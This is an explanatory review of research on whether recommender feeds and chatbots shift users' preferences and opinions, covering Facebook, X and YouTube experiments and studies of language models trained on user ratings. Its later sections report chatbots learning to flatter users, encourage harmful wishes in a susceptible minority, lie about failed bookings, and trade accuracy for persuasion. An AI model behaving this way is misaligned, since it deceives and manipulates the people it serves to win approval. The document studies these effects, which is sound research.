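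Facebook had a suitable tool in the holdout, a group of users who stay on an older version while everyone else moves to the new one. Gizmodo's catalogue includes a document titled "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout". If Facebook kept such a group for several years, and each year compared its choices and opinions with those of other users on the same posts, it could see whether the difference was growing.

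## Experiments and audits on live feeds

Facebook's leaked tests mostly measured clicks, comments and visits. Academic researchers have more often asked whether a feed changes what people like or believe. They usually assign people at random to different feeds for some weeks and then survey all of them.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many services display a predicted rating beside each item. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on whether that number affects people's own ratings. In two of them, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and gave higher ratings when the system had displayed a higher prediction. The effect depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, so they weren't just echoing the last number they had seen.

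The effect was also linear, so its consequences for training are easy to work out. Suppose a viewer's rating moves 30% (an invented figure) of the way from her own opinion to the displayed rating. If she would have given a programme 3 stars and the system displays 4, she gives it 3.3. The recorded error is then 0.7 stars instead of 1, so the system looks more accurate than it is. If the system learns from her rating and displays 3.3 to a similar viewer, that viewer gives 3.09. The error shrinks with each round, though more slowly than it would if people ignored the display. In the preference-amplification model described earlier, the estimate keeps rising instead.

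The rating a viewer gives straight after a programme may reflect how she uses a five-star scale more than what she wants. A better test would be to offer her the next episode a week later, with no rating on display, and see whether she watches it.

In 2025 Kasangu, Starke and Trattner, in *More of the Same?*, looked for changes in taste among 166 news readers. Participants said which of 12 topics they liked and saved at least five articles from a general feed. Two days later they answered the topic questions again and received a second feed. For half of them, 70% of the articles in this feed resembled the ones they had saved, and for the other half 30% did. Interest in the 12 topics hardly changed, and no change was statistically significant.

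This result shows only that stated interests were stable for two days after an ordinary selection of news. It can't show whether a matched feed changes people's interests, because participants answered the topic questions for the second time before they saw the matched or mismatched feed.

The study does offer some evidence on behaviour. People with the matched feed clicked on 5.5 articles, about as many as in the first session, while people with the mismatched feed fell from 5.8 to 4.1. Kasangu and colleagues call the difference between the groups' changes non-significant, although its p-value of 0.045 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The mismatched group was no less satisfied with the articles it chose.

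### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

The best-known political experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the American presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting users a feed with the newest posts first and left others with the ranked feed. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

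Participants with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform than those with the ranked feed. The ranked group spent 73% more time than the average American user, and the chronological group 37% more, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) gives the drop as 73%, apparently a misreading of the first figure. The chronological feed also changed what people saw on Facebook.

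| Approximate share of the Facebook feed | Ranked | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | 1.8% |

After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in their views on issues, affective polarization (dislike of the other party relative to one's own), political knowledge or other key attitudes. Most of the later experiments also measure affective polarization.

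Two companion experiments on Facebook changed the feed in other ways. One removed all reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 people (Princeton SPIA (2023)). This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. Participants knew less about current news afterwards, but their opinions did not detectably change. The other experiment reduced posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. It had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance. Posts from politically neutral sources replaced most of the removed posts, so the experiment didn't test the effect of seeing more posts from political opponents.

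Cunningham (2023) calculates that the effects on affective polarization in these three experiments were below 0.03 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a change of that size would move a typical person past about 1% of the population.

In the reshares experiment, 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and they used Facebook far more than average. Heavy users might be easier to influence because they see more, or harder because they have already seen so much. Michael Wagner, a professor the project appointed as its independent observer, considered the studies rigorous but wrote that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

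### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary changes to its ranked feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The published paper did not mention these "break-glass" measures. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that readers could therefore mistake the emergency feed for the ordinary one.

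Bagchi and colleagues used a different Meta dataset, which counts users' views of news links. From election day until early March 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than at other times of the year. Guess and colleagues had found that this kind of content was 41% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency measures might explain a considerable part of that difference.

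We can estimate how much of the difference was due to the measures. If untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed had 59. If the measures had lowered the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them. But they could have had this effect for only the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, which would put the figure at about 68. The ordinary ranked feed would therefore still have contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, by 22% or 32% instead of 41%.

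That estimate assumes that the measures left the chronological feed unchanged and that the two datasets are comparable. But the critics used published ratings of news sites, while the original study used reports against the accounts that posted. The critics also acknowledge that a surge of false election stories may have affected their figure.

The dispute leaves more doubt about the results on attitudes. If Facebook's ordinary feed is more divisive than its emergency feed, three months without the ordinary feed might have changed opinions even though three months without the emergency feed did not. The experiment cannot rule this out.

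The original researchers had written in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. *Science* later published their reply to the criticism along with an editorial. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the measures publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about them. The exact dates and effects of most of the 63 changes remain unknown outside the company.

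### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 experiment took people off a ranked feed they had used for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching both to and away from a ranked feed, without X's help. In 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers recruited American users through a survey company, recorded which feed each person already used, and paid them to use a randomly chosen one for seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

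| Outcome after seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Algorithmic, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Hostile to Ukraine's president Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
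| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved political opinions in a conservative direction. On an index of all the questions about policies and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect, even though that part of the experiment had three times as many participants, easily enough to detect a reversal of the same size. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

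With an interval this wide, only an estimate above about 0.08 could have reached significance, so the true effect may well be smaller than 0.12. The researchers checked that the result didn't come from people dropping out or from differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ in unrecorded ways, and they may react more strongly to a feed they had avoided.

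A browser extension collected the posts that some participants saw in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, where liberal posts still outnumbered them by almost two to one. Posts from news organizations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. On X, an average increase of two or three conservative posts in a hundred accompanied a detectable change in opinion, while changes of a similar size on Facebook did not. The number of posts of a given kind that people see seems to be a poor predictor of whether they will change their minds.

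Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the shift lasted because the algorithm had changed whom people followed. It introduced them to conservative activists, and they followed some of them. Posts from those activists would then appear in a chronological feed too. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who hadn't. This would explain why turning an algorithm off does little on X, and perhaps on Facebook too.

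Starting to follow conservative accounts probably doesn't explain the whole shift in opinion. The share of people following any such account was only 3.7 percentage points higher after the switch, while the opinions in the table moved by 4.7 to 7.5 points. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have added more, and others may have changed their minds because of posts from accounts they never followed.

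The direction of the shift is weak evidence of what a recommender learns by itself. The researchers note that the effects may depend on the platform owner's preferences, and X had changed owners the year before. But an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Most of the experiments on Facebook changed the order of the feed or the sources in it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) instead reranked posts by their content. A browser extension sent the posts in each participant's X feed to a language model, which identified those that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic measures. The extension then moved these posts down for some participants and up for others.

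The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants. People rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by about two points, and seeing more lowered them by about two points. The researchers compare this with about three years of change nationwide.

This shows that a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents within days, if it changes the right posts. It doesn't show that X's own ranking has this effect, since X favors hostile posts only to the extent that they get more replies and likes. It also doesn't show how long the feeling lasts. Milli and colleagues asked about readers' feelings immediately after each tweet, so their study also leaves open whether such reactions add up to a lasting change.

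### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Videos might be more persuasive than short posts. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested videos in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people in total, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a site that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage. Beside each video, they showed recommendations taken from YouTube and adjusted to be either balanced or slanted to one side.

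The slant affected which videos people watched but had little consistent effect on their policy opinions. Liu and colleagues argue that people who claim that algorithms polarize the public now have the burden of proof. That seems fair for claims about quick effects. Claims about gradual effects are harder to judge from these experiments, because participants watched only a few videos on an unfamiliar site where they had no subscriptions and no habit of returning.

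### From weeks to years

Stroud and Tucker, who led the academic side of the 2020 project, said they did not know why such large changes to the feed had not changed attitudes. Several explanations fit their data, with different implications for a feed that runs for years.

The changes were large only in relative terms. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, but this meant about two more posts in every hundred. The chronological feed also contained more political posts and fewer uncivil ones, and these two changes could have had opposite effects. People got much of their information elsewhere. Some replaced Facebook and Instagram with other algorithmic feeds, so the experiment partly compared one recommender with another. Iyer reports that users with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

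Like Facebook's own test without ranking, the experiment also couldn't remove ranking's effects on everybody else. If ranking has made political posts angrier, as the Polish and Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers, both groups saw the angrier posts.

The length of the experiment matters too. By Cunningham's figures, affective polarization in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations over the past 40 years, or 0.0275 a year. If Facebook's feed had caused all of this growth at a steady rate, three months without the feed would lower a person's polarization by only 0.007 standard deviations. The 2020 experiments could not have detected an effect that small, because doing so reliably would take about 300,000 people in each group, or somewhat fewer if researchers also used each person's earlier answers to reduce the noise.

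This doesn't make it likely that Facebook caused the growth, since much of it happened before Facebook existed. Cunningham argues only that small experimental effects are consistent with large total effects.

Whether small effects add up depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose that a feed pushes a person's attitude by $a$ standard deviations each day, and that each day a fraction $d$ of the accumulated change wears off. Then

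$$\text{change after } t \text{ days} = \frac{a}{d}\left(1 - e^{-dt}\right)$$

The table uses a daily push of 0.0003 standard deviations and two invented rates of fading.

| Rate of fading | After 90 days | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a day | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 0.1% a day | 0.026 | 0.25 |

Both changes are below 0.03 after 90 days, so a three-month experiment might well miss either one. After five years, the slow-fading change is about 40 times as large as the other. Researchers can estimate the rate of fading by surveying participants again some months after an experiment ends, which costs much less than running it for years.

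Simple extrapolation from the X results also fails in the other direction. One of the researchers said in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (PsyPost, 2026) that the effects appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people have used algorithmic feeds for years. But if opinions kept moving by 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks, they would move by 0.9 in a year, which nobody has observed, so the effect must level off. In the researchers' table, people who had switched to the algorithm held similar opinions after seven weeks to those who had used it all along, which is consistent with an effect that levels off quickly. However, that comparison is not randomized, because the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment.

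The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that views on current issues can shift within weeks, while political identity may take much longer. Someone who has voted for the same party for 20 years probably has a firmer opinion of that party than of an investigation in the news last month.

### Whether the user or the algorithm chose

Audits examine what a recommender shows without changing it for anyone. They are difficult mainly because users and recommenders respond to each other. If a man watches extreme videos and YouTube recommends them to him, an auditor can't tell from his viewing history which came first.

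*Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) isolates the effect of a post's position in Reddit's largest political community. Software there orders posts by a numerical score, and part of the code was public. When two posts have almost the same score, a tiny difference decides which comes first, so their order is practically random. Comparing such posts, Moehring found that moving from second place to first raised the number of comments on a post by 43.6%. The post and the readers' tastes stayed the same, so the extra comments came from the ranking.

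Moehring then used a model of readers' choices to predict what would happen if Reddit ranked these posts separately for each person to get the most comments. People who usually commented on articles from credible publishers would keep doing so. People who preferred less credible publishers would see even more of them. A ranking that also gave weight to credibility would raise the average user's share of engagement with highly credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points and reduce total engagement by 2%, a loss Moehring calls modest. The study didn't measure anyone's opinions, and the personalized rankings existed only in the model.

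Researchers have often used automated accounts to audit YouTube. In a study published in 2023, Haroon and colleagues trained about 100,000 of them, each on videos with a particular political leaning, and recorded what YouTube recommended. They found that the recommendations matched each account's leaning. As the accounts followed the recommendations further, more of the suggested videos came from conspiracy and other problematic channels, especially for accounts trained on far-right videos, though these channels never made up more than a few percent of recommendations.

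An automated account that follows every recommendation shows where the system would lead someone who never made a choice. Hosseinmardi and colleagues instead studied real people, using the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They reported in 2021 that viewers of far-right videos often reached them through searches or links on other sites, and that people did not generally move to more extreme videos as they kept watching. They concluded that viewing mostly reflected what people were looking for.

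Some of the same researchers combined the two methods in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, from 2024. They gave several automated accounts one real user's viewing history, so that YouTube would treat them all like that user. One account then kept watching what the user had actually watched next, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the first one.

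The difference between these accounts estimates how much the user's own choices contributed. For example, if 40% of a user's next videos were partisan, but only 25% were for the accounts that followed the recommendations, the user's choices would have added 15 percentage points. In the actual results, accounts that only followed recommendations saw less partisan content than the users they had copied, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of such content. In a further test, accounts with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. The suggestions beside the videos lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while those on the home page changed more slowly.

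This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender, at the time of the audit, did not push people towards more extreme videos than they would have chosen themselves. It is much weaker evidence about where their tastes came from, because the bots copied histories that earlier recommendations had helped to shape. If a man acquired his taste for partisan videos from five years of YouTube's suggestions, the audit would count that taste as entirely his own, because the method starts from his present taste. The recommender could have changed him a great deal and still appear moderate. Detecting such a change requires a comparison with similar people who did not get the same recommendations.

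### Comparing long-exposed and newly exposed users

*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes such a comparison, which Google developed for advertisements. The researchers wanted to know whether people who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore advertisements in general. An ordinary A/B test mixes this learning with the immediate effect of the change, because people shown more advertisements will click differently even on the first day.

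They separated the two with an additional group. The first group sees the changed page every day for months. The additional group is newly drawn from other users each day, sees the changed page on that day only, and so has almost no time to learn. On any given day both groups see the same kind of page, and the difference between them comes from their past:

$$\text{learned change} = \frac{\text{click rate of long-exposed users}}{\text{click rate of newly exposed users}} - 1$$

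If long-exposed users click on 2.7% of advertisements and newly exposed users on 3.0%, the long-exposed users have become 10% less likely to click. Season, news and changes elsewhere on the site affect both groups equally. Experimenters can also end the treatment, show everyone the same page, and see whether the groups still behave differently.

Google found that people did learn, over a period of months. Worse advertisements made them less willing to click on any, while better or fewer ones made them more willing. Partly because of these results, the company halved the number of advertisements in mobile search, expecting that users' greater willingness to click would eventually make up for the lost revenue. The system had therefore changed its users' behaviour, but showing them too many advertisements reduced its influence over them.

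The same design can test for growing persuasiveness if it includes more than one version of the recommender. A company could keep its 2024 and 2026 rankers and run both during the same six months, with the same value formula and pool of items. It would randomly assign some users to each ranker and others to a plain feed. Each day, it would also draw small groups to see one of the rankers for that day only. At the end, everyone would choose from the same list of videos. The hypothetical results that follow give the share of quarrels among the videos people choose from that list.

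| Feed during the previous six months | If only selection improved | If persuasion grew |
|---|---|---|
| Plain feed | 20% | 20% |
| 2024 ranker | 22% | 22% |
| 2026 ranker | 22% | 26% |

In both cases, people given the 2026 ranker for just one day might watch more than those given the 2024 ranker, because it selects items better. Only the last column shows the 2026 ranker also having a larger effect on what people later choose for themselves, six percentage points compared with two for the 2024 ranker. That would be the kind of persuasive drift that comes from induced preference shifts. To measure effects on opinions too, the company would ask everyone the same questions, and it would have to follow the people who quit.

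A ranker trained in 2024 has no data on newer songs, events or authors, so it would probably perform worse in 2026 than it did in 2024. Part of the difference between it and the current ranker would then come from stale data. To measure that part, engineers could train the 2024 software on recent data and run it as an additional test group. Like an ordinary A/B test, this experiment would not measure the effects of anything producers have learned since 2024.

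The feed experiments described above each compare one version of a recommender with an alternative, not with its successor. Gauthier and colleagues warn that a platform can also change the version being studied without telling anyone. Independent researchers would also struggle to recruit enough people to compare successive versions. If one ranker shifts opinions by 0.02 standard deviations and its successor by 0.03, detecting the difference takes roughly 157,000 answers for each ranker. At the response rate of Kuaishou's satisfaction survey, which is below 2%, researchers would have to send the question to about eight million users of each. For comparison, Meta's test of its interest survey included over ten million people.

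## Language models trained on user ratings and on persuasion

A recommender can only show existing items, whereas a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a new one for each reader. It can therefore supply a flattering remark that people would reward but that nobody has written yet.

With language models, researchers can also measure whether training on people's responses makes a system more persuasive, which the feed experiments did not do. They can randomly assign new people to discuss the same subject with the model from before or after the training, then compare how many change their minds.

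### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran what appears to be the first controlled test of training a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with a small Meta model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test conversations. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

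| Conversation | What the simulated user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

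The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in larger models from another family.

In these first tests every user rewarded bad replies, which is unlikely among people seeking therapy. The researchers therefore made only a minority of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. Even when 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

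An example with invented numbers shows why training leads to this. Suppose sensible users approve of good advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while gameable users approve of good advice 30% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone good advice gets 79.0% approval, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets 11.6%. Giving harmful encouragement only to the gameable users, and good advice to the rest, gets 80.2%, which a company that tracked average approval would see as a small improvement.

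Williams and his co-authors tried two fixes. They first mixed examples from standard safety datasets into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they improved the chatbot's scores on published tests for flattery and toxic language. The second fix used another language model to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

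The published tests were also poor at detecting the problem. A chatbot trained with users, 2% of whom were gameable, scored the same as before training, probably because the tests didn't include the cues that identify such users.

The experiment is good evidence that a model trained on users' ratings will learn to exploit a weakness in them if one exists. It can't show how common such weaknesses are, because the researchers wrote them into the instructions for the simulated users. They also acknowledge that the advice conversations were unrealistic.

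### How real people rate chatbots

Later studies suggest that real ratings reward some of the same behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 1,604 people took part in two experiments on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them too readily. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, although the sycophantic replies made them less inclined to act considerately towards others.

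*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. At least in the short term, users gave higher ratings than average to conversations that could disempower them, for instance by distorting their picture of reality. Users who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, but they are the ones whose ratings a company would train on.

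In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained a chatbot using the hearts that people can attach to Meta AI's replies. About 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. People who like the chatbot would be more likely both to give hearts and to return, so the correlation doesn't show that hearts bring people back.

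Han and his co-authors trained a model to predict hearts and added its predictions to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on hearts increased them by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased them by 28%. If 0.1% of replies received a heart before, 28% is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The chatbot's tone became noticeably more cheerful. With too much weight on hearts, it repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation. The model that predicted hearts also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal.

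According to the paper's introduction, the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but the scores for both fell in its results. A cheerful farewell does little harm in itself, but it shows that a deployed chatbot can gain approval without giving better answers.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

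These facts are well established, but the cause is less certain. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that the combination may have contributed to the flattery. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same update without them, and it doesn't mention such a test in its account.

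OpenAI had been more definite about the cause in its first statement, three days earlier. As quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said the flattery resulted from having "focused too much on short-term feedback."

OpenAI had tested the update before release. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. A small A/B test then suggested that users liked it, and the company gave this result more weight than the testers' impressions.

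That A/B test judged the model by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Since the thumbs ratings were also part of the training reward, the model was almost guaranteed to do well on them. The test couldn't measure whether users were better off, and a more flattering model would have scored better. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

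The flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to recognise it within two days of the full release. If the model had flattered only a small group of users, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the flattery would have been much harder to notice.

### Training a model to change minds

A chatbot can win someone's approval by agreeing with them, without changing their opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They instructed every model to persuade and trained some of them to do it better, so persuasion was the stated aim rather than a side effect of seeking approval.

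The three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the participants' answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The most successful training method used a reward model, a program that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted effect. The researchers also tried training chatbots to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations.

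| Change to the model | Effect on opinions, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the initial training | +1.59 | Mixed |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

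The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. It raised the effect of commercial models by only about 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

Personalization added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. The personalized models received the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some versions also received nine facts such as age and party. Better training therefore increased persuasion more than personalization did.

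The largest gain in the table came from OpenAI's own training. The researchers estimate that the two versions of GPT-4o are the same size, yet the later one was clearly more persuasive in the same experiment. This is persuasive drift over about seven months in a widely used system. The researchers didn't test the flattering update, which came a month later. Two versions are too few to establish a trend, and people outside OpenAI don't know which part of the training caused the increase. The experiment also measured how well each version persuades when told to, which may differ from how much it influences people in ordinary use.

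The models seem to have persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Of eight strategies, an instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Across these strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

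False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Errors may become more common when a model includes as many claims as possible. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimate an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across all conditions. About 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

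### Against debaters, and months later

Newer models have out-persuaded experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations that 6,923 people had with models or human persuaders. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved opinions 4.6 points further. When the researchers limited the models to human message length and speed, the models did no better than coached debaters. This supports the idea that the models' advantage comes from the amount of information they provide.

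The final experiment measured behaviour by letting each participant give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to a model raised it by 21 pence.

The models shifted opinions by an average of 13.9 points in the first two of these experiments, compared with 11.8 points for the best GPT-4o in the earlier study. The difference doesn't establish further drift, since the later study used only the most effective instruction and ten issues that the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. Measuring drift would require running the older models again on the same issues.

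Most of the effect on opinions faded. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, leaving about 14%. If opinions faded at a constant rate, as in the earlier formula for feeds, a loss of 60% in the first month would leave about 0.01% after ten. The two studies used different models and issues, and the interval around 1.9 is wide (0.4 to 3.3). Still, the results suggest that fading slows down and that a small part of the change may last.

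If so, repeated conversations could have a larger combined effect than the rapid early fading suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research. They found no lasting effect on donations after four and a half months.

### What carries over to feeds

The reward model chose among a dozen candidate replies by predicting how a person would respond, which is also how a feed chooses among posts. Both systems have to extrapolate from very little explicit feedback, whether hearts or survey answers.

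Differences between users probably matter more in a feed than they did for the simulated chatbot, which had only a short description of each user. A recommender may have years of their behaviour. Williams and his co-authors point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because a model usually has no information about them. A recommender trains on the reactions of the same people it is learning about, so it has the information to treat a susceptible minority differently.

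This can be consistent with the small effect of personalization on political opinions, because people can differ greatly in what they approve of and still respond to the same arguments. A long viewing history also gives a model much more information about a person than a few facts do, so the small effect may not apply to feeds.

The persuasion results depend heavily on dialogue. In the 2025 study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The conversations averaged nine minutes, and participants were paid. Few people would spend that long on a post in a feed, and a post can't answer their objections. But feeds have other advantages, since people may return to them every day for years.

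The simulations also provide little evidence about long-term planning. The chatbots trained on conversations of one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and the harmful behaviour didn't increase much. Their results look more like a myopic system exploiting weaknesses users already have than a long-horizon system creating new ones.

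A chatbot can also change what people ask of it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how a model could improve its score without getting better at any given request, by leading users towards requests it handles well. For example, it could offer an easy follow-up task. This resembles a recommender that moves people towards tastes it can easily satisfy. An A/B test can therefore show a gain when the model's abilities haven't improved.

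*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a Meta model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch beat the baseline, the best by 8.8% on one measure of engagement and 19.4% on another. The main reward came from trained annotators. The team also predicted whether real users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up, but it found such signals noisy, so it used the predictions only to select training examples.

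This shows that repeated training can keep raising engagement, but not that the characters became better at changing people. The models also got better at following instructions, from 59.2% to 84.8%, and pictures generated during chats added to engagement, so people may have talked more because the product had improved. The tests were too short to detect a slow change in what users wanted, and they did not measure whether users were glad of the extra time.

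### Advertisements and videos made to order

Companies now also generate items for feeds. Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the tool's language model on pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their text, treating the one with the higher click rate as better. For ten weeks in early 2024, they randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either the new model or the one it was built from.

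The new model raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7%. The standard error implies a range of about 0.6% to 13% for that increase, so the true effect could be tiny. The test compared the same system in live use before and after training on people's responses. But advertisers with the new model also created more text variations, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8. Meta's software favours the variations that perform best, so some of the gain may have come from having more to choose from.

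The experiment covers only one round of training on old data, and advertisers still decided which texts to use. Jiang and colleagues suggest training further rounds on the results of the generated advertisements, but whether the click rate would keep rising is unknown. They describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to measure as precisely.

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) uses a model to predict which generated versions will do well, then runs live tests to identify the best of them. In two field experiments, AI-refined versions were concentrated among the top performers. This study also measured engagement, not purchases.

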